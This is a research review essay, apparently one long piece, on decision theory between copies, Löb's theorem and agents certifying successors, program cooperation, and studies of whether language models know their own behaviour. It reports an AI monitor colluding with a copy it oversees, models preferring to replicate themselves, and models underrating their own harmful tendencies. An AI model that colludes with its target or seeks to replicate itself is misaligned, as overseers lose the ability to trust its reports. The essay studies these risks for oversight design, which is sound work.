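The agent gets one point more by defecting, whatever the copy does. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, so it recommends defection, and two copies that follow it get 1 point each. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome the agent should expect if it learns that it has taken that action. An agent that is certain its copy will choose as it does should expect 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperation.

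The agents don't have to know at the start that they are copies. In another example, two identical agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and assumes that if it isn't, its strategy was drawn at random from a pool of deterministic strategies. Cooperating gains a point if the other is a copy and loses one if not, so an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be a copy.

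Suppose α is 10%. Both agents defect in the first round and, because they are identical, keep making the same choices. Each match is evidence that they are copies, because a strategy from the pool might have chosen differently. If the share of the pool consistent with the moves so far halves each round, the probability each agent assigns to facing a copy rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%, so both cooperate from the fifth round onwards. But if 30% of the pool always defects against a defector, that share can't fall below 30%, and the agents never become confident enough to cooperate. With this pool, they could cooperate only if α exceeded 23%.

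The result thus depends on the agents' initial probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α by arguing that a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. Philosophers still dispute whether cooperation is rational, but the forecast doesn't depend on that dispute, since a causal decision theorist can agree that an exact copy will do the same thing and still recommend defecting. Cooperation also doesn't prove that an agent has recognised its copy. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates because it wrongly believes that its own choice causes the other's.

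The inference also depends on how similar the two agents' situations are. In the twin game, both receive the same input and face the same choice. A copy that reviews code does not share the writer's input, so its verdict is much weaker evidence of what the writer did. Randomness also weakens the inference. If an agent already knows that it and its copy each cooperate 70% of the time, with separate random draws, it learns nothing more about the copy's choice from its own. The two make the same choice only 58% of the time.

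## Can a system prove that it, or a copy of it, is trustworthy?

An agent that knows it faces an exact copy of itself can predict the copy's choice from its own. Approving a copy as a substitute or an overseer is harder, because the agent has to vouch for decisions that neither has made yet. If an agent acts only on mathematical proof, it must prove that its copy is trustworthy before handing over its work. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that it cannot prove this in general. However, Löb's theorem also allows two programs that read each other's code to prove that they will cooperate.

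### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Numbers can encode strings of symbols, and proofs are strings of symbols, so PA can express statements about proofs, including proofs in PA itself.

Let T be a theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list. Let □φ mean "T proves φ", and let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and T can express its own consistency as ¬□⊥. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if T is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□⊥.

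Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers every statement φ:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who accepts T's axioms will accept this formula for every φ, but T proves it only when it also proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". Gödel's theorem is the case in which φ is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, which states that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

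The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability. First, if T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T. Second, T proves that if "φ implies ψ" and φ are both provable in T, then so is ψ. Third, T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T. The proof also uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", built with Gödel's method for self-referential sentences, the logical counterpart of quining. The proof then assumes that T proves □φ → φ.

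1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. By the first two facts, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → φ.
5. That formula is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem in 2013 to agents that build other agents. Suppose an agent runs a command only if T proves that the command is safe, meaning that it will never delete a company's records. Before the agent starts a copy that follows the same rule and will handle tomorrow's commands, it must prove that every command the copy runs will be safe.

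The agent can prove from the copy's code that the copy runs a command *c* only if T proves "*c* is safe". It must still infer "*c* is safe" from "T proves that *c* is safe". It can't check the commands individually, because it doesn't know which ones the copy will run. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought any useful account of trust had to allow for this ignorance, and they called this requirement the Vingean principle (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025, *Understanding Trust*).

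So the agent needs T to prove □(*c* is safe) → (*c* is safe) for every command *c*. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every command is safe, including one that deletes all the records. T can also prove that this command is unsafe, by following its run to the first deletion, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the implication for every command.

Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It also applies to an agent's trust in its own future reasoning because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. But the obstacle does not show that the copy is unreliable, since T's theorems may all be true and the copy may never run a harmful command. An engineer who assumes that T proves only truths can approve the copy, but T cannot prove that assumption.

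### Weaker successors and restricted ones

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can approve a successor that reasons in PA. If PA proved a command safe and the command then deleted a record, PA could also prove the deletion. PA would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the axiom added in PA+1.

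The drawback is that the agents' theories get weaker with each handover, as Bill Hibbard describes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A sequence that starts with PA+10 reaches PA after ten handovers, and no agent in it can approve an exact copy of itself. According to Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. By Löb's theorem, these sequences cannot consist of one ordinary theory repeatedly proving its own soundness.

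Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then needs to accept only particular conclusions. If the second agent supplies its proofs, as in proof-carrying code, the first can check them without trusting the second in general. The corresponding restriction for a machine that rewrites itself limits which parts of its code it may change. The drawback is that the first agent has to stay involved in every action.

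Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like L. These logics assume counterparts of the three facts in Löb's proof. A logic that keeps sentences like L and lets agents trust themselves must give up at least one of these counterparts. Without the first, for example, an agent might know something but be unable to know that it knows it.

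### Probabilistic reflection

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced proof with probability. They considered a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence in a language that can also describe P. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no such language can define its own truth, because it would contain a sentence that was true exactly if it was false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the work, describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The reflection principle requires, for all fractions *a* and *b*:

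If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

Some sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", where P(G) is the probability the system assigns to G. If P(G) were 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.2 and 0.4. That implies G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the system would similarly assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(G) being within any range around 0.5, however narrow, but is not certain whether P(G) is below 0.5. It can identify its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness, and this limit prevents the contradiction.

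The original proof shows that such a P exists but not how to compute it, as the 2013 post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later described one that a program can approximate with guesses that eventually settle, as with some reflective oracles. Part of Gödel's limit still applies. P can satisfy the principle and assign probability 1 to its own coherence, that is, to its obeying the laws of probability. But *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and also satisfies a version of the reflection principle stated in its own language.

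### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a method that a computer could, in principle, use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while a slower process proves theorems one by one. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% is a price of 70 cents. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

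The sentence "On day *n*, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 80%" has a new version for each day. Traders would profit by buying it at a price clearly below 80 cents, since it would then be true, and by selling it at a price clearly above 80 cents, since it would then be false. Once the inductor has learned the pattern, its price for the sentence approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it will fall on. A stable price exists because the traders' orders must change gradually as prices change, which is also why the fixed points in the last section exist.

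An inductor based on PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. But if PA is consistent, the inductor learns to give a probability near 1 to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction below a certain length. That length can be enormous, because it can grow with the inductor's step number *n* as fast as any computable function.

The inductor can also trust its future beliefs without knowing what they will be. Suppose we ask it how likely φ is, assuming that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely. Once it has learned how its beliefs develop, it will answer about 95% or more, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely. Paradoxical sentences are an exception, such as "The inductor will later give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor assumes that the later probability will be exactly 50%, the sentence is false under that assumption, and the inductor gives it a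 probability near 0. If it assumes only that the later probability will be very close to 50%, it answers roughly 50%.

This is close to what the proof-based agent lacked, but the guarantees are much weaker. They hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so they do not cover any particular early decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also only assigns probabilities and does not choose actions.

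Demski and colleagues sketch theorems for agents that choose actions by comparing the average payoff they expect from each. In their sense, an agent trusts its later self if it expects to gain nothing by modifying that self. Their most realistic theorem covers an agent that knows the rule its later self will use to choose, but not what it will choose. The theorem assumes that each modification changes the later self's response to only one situation. It also assumes that the agent does not underestimate how good its later choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move. Even without these assumptions, this kind of trust would not show that an agent is safe, because an agent with harmful goals could also expect to gain nothing by modifying its later self.

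### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other. If two programs instead run each other's code to predict the other's choice, neither ever finishes.

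FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot meets an identical FairBot, it seems they could both cooperate or both defect, since either outcome fits their rule. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If PA proves C, FairBot has the proof it is looking for and cooperates, so C is true.
2. PA can derive step 1 from FairBot's code, so PA proves □C → C.
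3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof of C and cooperates.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different texts. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. It therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Assuming PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same derivation to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

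FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch addressed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that its opponent cooperates. For large *k*, two DupocBots cooperate. The proof that one cooperates can describe its search in general terms, which keeps the proof short enough to find. If the proof had to reproduce the search, it would have to include a proof that the other bot finds a proof, and so on without limit.

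Duclaux and colleagues verified this result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also settled an open problem about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot and, in their proof system, turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

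| Programs | Outcome for large *k* |
|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two CupodBots end up worse off than two DupocBots, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more generous. When identical programs meet, Löb's theorem provides a proof of whichever action a proof would trigger, so two CupodBots both defect and two DupocBots both cooperate.

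### Why Löb's theorem helps in one case and hinders in the other

Both results depend on whether T can prove □φ → φ. For FairBot, φ is a statement about its own action, and a proof of φ makes FairBot take that action. PA can therefore derive □C → C from the program's code, without assuming that PA is reliable in general. For the agent that approves commands, a proof that a command is safe does not make it safe. T could infer the command's safety from the existence of a proof only by relying on its own general reliability, which T cannot prove.

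It can be dangerous when proving a claim makes it true. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) calls this a "self-endorsement hazard". Suppose a system publishes every proof it finds, and it can prove that publishing a proof that a bank run will happen would cause the run. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that the run will happen, and it causes the run by publishing that proof.

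### Do language models face the obstacle?

Language models do not choose their outputs by searching for proofs. Hibbard observed in 2014 that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. A model that approves a copy's work has no fixed theory whose consistency is in question, and the three facts used in Löb's proof need not hold for its judgements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* calls it plausible that a system which revises its estimates in response to informal arguments could trust itself, though when the paper was written, nobody knew how to build the kind of estimator it describes.

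*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models that see other instances as part of themselves accept being replaced by those instances and prefer to replicate themselves. Such a model might approve a copy or successor even when it should not, which is the opposite of the proof-based agent's problem.

Current self-improving systems mostly rely on tests. Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. He later co-developed a more practical design, described in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by Wang, Piękos and colleagues. In this design, coding agents edit their own code, and the system estimates which versions are worth developing further. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score on coding benchmarks is an imperfect guide to its potential for further self-improvement. More logical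 strength would not fix this, because the problem is what the benchmark measures.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that limits of computability carry over to the reward models, test suites and automated reviewers that developers use to judge changes. It also argues that searching for good changes instead of certifying them does not help if whatever proposes the changes can adapt to the evaluator. But its constructions use Kleene's recursion theorem to build proposals around a given evaluator, so they are closer to the program D than to the Löbian obstacle.

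*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concludes that the obstacle prevents a system from fully certifying a successor but not from improving itself, and calls only for approximate trust over a limited period. The best argument for wanting proofs is that approximate trust can become less reliable over many generations. If each approval has a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 approvals are all right is only about 37%.

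Even then, a developer could use proof-carrying code and verify every new version with the same fixed checker. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on self-trust, prefers a similar approach, in which the AI does not change the upper level of its learning algorithm. The obstacle returns only if the system is allowed to replace the checker or must accept a successor's conclusions without seeing the proofs.

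Cooperation by proof does not carry over directly to language models, because no language model can read another's weights and prove how it will behave. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs with partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what its opponent observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both defect. For example, a program that passes a set of tests can still defect on any input outside the set. In their experiments with simple programs, more transparency led to more cooperation. Between an AI monitor and its target, such cooperation could be collusion, in which the monitor does not report its target's misconduct. That is a reason to limit what a monitor and its target can learn about each other, particularly if they are copies, though the experiments did not involve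 language models.

To test whether the Löbian obstacle matters in practice, researchers could let an AI system improve its own proof-writing software, including the checker, but only after proving in the old checker that the new one accepts nothing false. Löb's theorem implies that the system could not approve even an exact copy of the old checker under this rule, however capable it became. It is unknown how many useful improvements the system would lose as a result. If a second system with a fixed checker improved just as quickly, the obstacle would be easy to avoid. If the first system stalled, and began improving again when researchers added an axiom asserting that the old checker was reliable, the obstacle would be a real constraint. A theorem could also settle much of the question by bounding the errors of a learning agent with limited computing power after a definite number of self-modifications.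 Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to prove a theorem for such agents, and expect even that result to be "woefully unrealistic".

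## Do language models know their own behaviour better than outsiders do?

The agents in the last section had to prove things about their copies, but a developer can ask a language model what it would do in some situation, then put it in that situation and check. A correct answer doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself, because an outsider might have given the same one. For example, almost anyone could predict that a commercial chatbot will refuse to help build a bomb.

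Privileged access is knowledge that a system has of itself and that an equally informed outsider lacks. To test for it, researchers give a model and an outsider, usually another model, the same information and ask both to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model has privileged access only if it predicts better than the outsider. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares a model without privileged access to a person who correctly reports having a fever after reading a thermometer that anyone else could have read.

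They asked four models about their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Whatever the real setting was, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same text.

### Models trained to predict their own answers

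In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, without writing out any reasoning. For example, a model might have to state the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The researchers then checked each prediction by running the model on the original prompt in a separate context.

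At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

| Target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
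|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one of them being more capable. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without any new training in forecasting. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

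Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out what they would answer while reading the question and then picking out the property they were asked about. That would explain why the models failed to predict anything about a long answer, such as its length or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models at a task that matters more for safety, predicting whether they would give in to pressure or hints from a user. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

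### The similarity objection

A model's general expectations about how text continues will fit its own outputs best, even if it has no access to its own workings. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair comparison needs an outsider nearly identical to the target model. As outsiders, they used versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

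Song and colleagues tested 21 open models. They first compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences, then asked it which sentence was better English. A model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25, and matched those of a nearly identical model about as well. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. After accounting for similarity between models, the researchers found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's.

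This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models were trained to predict themselves and did a different task. But it leaves their result open to another explanation, since Llama and GPT-4o are quite different models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) contains evidence for both sides. After fine-tuning, models explained their own computations better than other models did, even more capable ones. However, the more similar two models were, the better one could explain the other.

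Which explanation is right hardly matters for oversight by copies, because a copy has the same weights and so has whatever knowledge of the model's general tendencies those weights make available. The original can know more than its copy only about its own current run.

### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as "constellations". Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations of Claude models while asking them whether they detected an "injected thought". The text contained no clue to the answer. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never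 claimed to detect one.

Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words. The same injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous reply. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, it called the word intentional. It apparently checked the word against its earlier activations, and he could make it answer wrongly by altering them.

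Later work suggests that models detect less than this experiment seems to imply. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it with 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, detected 54% of injections in its best layer, but it never named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without being able to identify it.

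Some of the detections may just come from a tendency to say yes. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, injections also led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) traces the effect in small models to a general bias towards answering yes, even to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

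Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported these prompts as injections, and still couldn't tell the two apart when given a choice between "prompt manipulation" and "injection". Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's test requires privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection, but they object that a model could pass it with only a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They could not run their version on the Claude models Lindsey used.

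Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found part of the mechanism of introspection in three model families. They kept the text fixed and injected a concept at one of ten positions in it. They then studied the models' attention heads, which carry information between positions. One small group of heads influences whether the model reports a change at all, and another helps select the position it reports. Intervening on the first group could suppress the report even when the second group was supplying the location. A model can therefore contain information about its own state and still fail to report it.

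Singh and colleagues also examined studies in which models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. One label measured how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. They trained a simple classifier that received only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the model's later processing. The classifier predicted one version of the label with 50% accuracy for a Llama model and 57% for a Gemma model, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. In another of these tests, Singh and colleagues used labels that still depended on the activations but no longer on the meaning of the text, and the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

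### Do a model's explanations reveal more than an outsider's?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case that self-knowledge has practical value. They gave a model a short description, for instance of a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Other models then predicted the first model's judgement on a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors.

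Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations removed more of the errors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families.

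The advantage is consistent but small, and an outsider's explanation provides most of the benefit. Every outsider came from a different model family, so similarity could also explain the advantage. Private reasoning is a less likely cause, because the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, had an advantage too.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

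More access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily help an outsider predict its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models make in ordinary use. One model misstated what a short function does in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the function's parameters. An outside AI agent had to predict whether such edits would change the target model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the target model's activations did not improve the agent's predictions. Training the target models to make these predictions did help, even with new kinds of prompts, but Karvonen and colleagues deliberately do not call this introspection. An improvement after training is evidence of privileged access only if an outsider with the same training does worse.

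### Forecasts of general tendencies

Developers usually care more about how often a model would lie under pressure or misuse a tool than about its next word. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models could forecast such behaviour in themselves. They used nine evaluations and twelve models, counting three twice because they ran them both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, separately for many school and university subjects. They then compared the model's forecasts with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the forecasts didn't help identify which situations were riskier.

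| Source of the forecast | Information given | Correlation with the target's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The target, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The target, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The target, about itself | Its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| Another model, about the target | The same record | +0.28 |
| The target, about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
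| The target, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models (averaged) | None from the target | +0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the two questions did about equally well. The +0.35 figure slightly overstates how well the outsiders did, because averaging several forecasts usually cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison that takes each model's forecasts separately, the forecasts correlated +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so any advantage from privileged access was very small.

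In some evaluations, little of the behaviour to be predicted was specific to one model. In one, nearly all models found the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation was model-specific. In some evaluations of agents, that share was as high as 97% and the models still forecast poorly, but they had seen only the opening of a long task, which would be hard for anyone to forecast.

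The models estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 points when they had the exact questions. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore poor reassurance. The largest models were not detectably better at reporting on themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

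### Why the studies disagree

The studies ask models to predict different things. Binder and colleagues asked about a single short answer, Lindsey about a current disturbance, and Blandfort and Pawar about rates over many situations. To see whether this explains the disagreement, Blandfort and Pawar trained models in a similar way to Binder and colleagues. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models also got much better at single prompts without a clear gain in reporting their general tendencies.

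Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible reason. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain much of the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to the forecast. But how often the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations depends on its weights as a whole, and no single run computes that rate. Training can teach the model to memorise the rate for one type of question, but this won't help it with other types.

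Whether models show an advantage in knowing their own behaviour also depends on the outsider they are compared with. Binder's and Mayne's teams found an advantage over quite different models. The advantage disappeared when Song and colleagues compared models with near-twins, and when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same model about AI agents in general. These controls exclude more of the rival explanations, so on present evidence privileged access is narrow at best. It may cover short answers and some current internal states, but there is no good evidence that it covers the tendencies a safety monitor would want to know about.

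### Training a model on its own record changes its behaviour

The obvious remedy is to train a model on a record of what it does. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using a bias that varies a lot between models. They measured how much more often each model admitted to a behaviour when the question was worded so that admitting it meant answering yes rather than no. The correlation between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's forecasts of its own bias and its actual bias rose from −0.17 before training to about +0.7 afterwards.

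But the training also changed the bias, by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and only 5 in Gemma-4-31B. As a result, Llama's self-descriptions partly reflected its behaviour before the training. A developer could measure the new behaviour, train on that record instead, and repeat. If this process converged, it would reach a fixed point, where the model's behaviour matches its training record. Gemma was close to a fixed point after one round.

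This resembles the economists' problem of publishing a forecast that stays true after people have reacted to it. In both cases, making the forecast changes the behaviour being forecast, and repeated correction may or may not converge. But a fine-tuned model changes because the same weights produce both its forecasts and its behaviour. Nothing pushes the change towards making the forecast false, unlike in Ismael's box with two lights, which receives each forecast and always does the opposite. The change can be small, and a fixed point may well exist.

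A developer can also avoid the problem by leaving the original model unchanged and training a copy to predict the original's behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses this arrangement and acknowledges that it is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the explainer. This usually doesn't matter in practice, since the developer wants a prediction about the model in use and a copy can make it.

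### The theorems do not explain the weak results

Current models' poor self-prediction is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the impossibility theorems. In the forecasting experiments, a model forecasts its behaviour in one context and acts in another without seeing the forecast, so it cannot respond to it by doing something else. The theorems also rule out only perfect prediction on every question, or success at tasks that conflict with each other, and a correlation of +0.04 is far below those limits.

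The theorems also give no reason to expect a model to be as bad at forecasting AI agents in general as it is at forecasting itself. The behaviour was fairly predictable, since the average of other models' behaviour reached +0.53 as a predictor. If later models predict themselves far better, that won't refute the theorems, because even a model with an otherwise perfect record could not correctly answer Wolpert's question "Is your answer no?"

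### An experiment that could decide

The most informative experiment would combine Binder's training with Song's twins. Researchers would train several versions of one model from different random starting points, find situations where the versions behave differently, and leave one version unchanged as the target. They would then train a copy of the target and a copy of each twin to predict the target's behaviour, using the same record of that behaviour, and test them on single answers and general tendencies. If the target's copy did better than expected from its similarity to the target, its weights would give it knowledge that even a near-identical outsider lacks. If accuracy simply rose with similarity, Song and colleagues would be right.

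Some small open models already have twins, trained separately by the same method, but small models may be too weak for the test. In Binder's experiments, GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting its own behaviour. Running the test on a large model would probably require somebody to pay to train it several times.

Blandfort and Pawar propose less demanding tests of why models misjudge their general tendencies. One is to have a model write out its answer to each question before judging what it would do. If its forecasts improve sharply, it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unless told to. Another is to train a simple classifier to predict a model's tendencies from its activations. If the classifier is right where the model's own report is wrong, the activations contain information that the model isn't reporting.

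## Does a copy of a model catch the errors the model makes?

A model that is poor at predicting its own behaviour could still be good at reviewing its own work, because a reviewer has the finished work to read. The Claude Code team relies on this when one instance of Claude reviews code that another has written. The reviewing copy has to notice mistakes, including ones it might have made itself, but it doesn't have to predict the writer or prove that the writer's future decisions will be sound.

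### The case for a copy and the case against

A copy is as able as its target, and there may be no other available reviewer that is. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) study copies in *VeriHarness* because when the best available model did the work, no stronger model can check it. Using a copy also costs little, since the developer has already trained it and knows how to run it. A copy that sees only the finished action hasn't followed the reasoning that led to the target's error, and it can concentrate on a figure that the target considered only briefly during a long task.

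A deterministic copy that receives the same input as the target model cannot catch an error the target missed, because it performs the same calculation and reaches the same conclusion. Running more such copies gives the developer no new information. Randomness helps with some errors. If a model gets a sum wrong one time in five because of an unlucky draw, a second attempt will probably expose the mistake. But most attempts will repeat an error that the model learned in training.

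A copy that reviews a model's output has the same weights as the model but a different input, so it usually shares some of the model's errors but not all of them. The more often the two err on the same cases, the less the review adds.

### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

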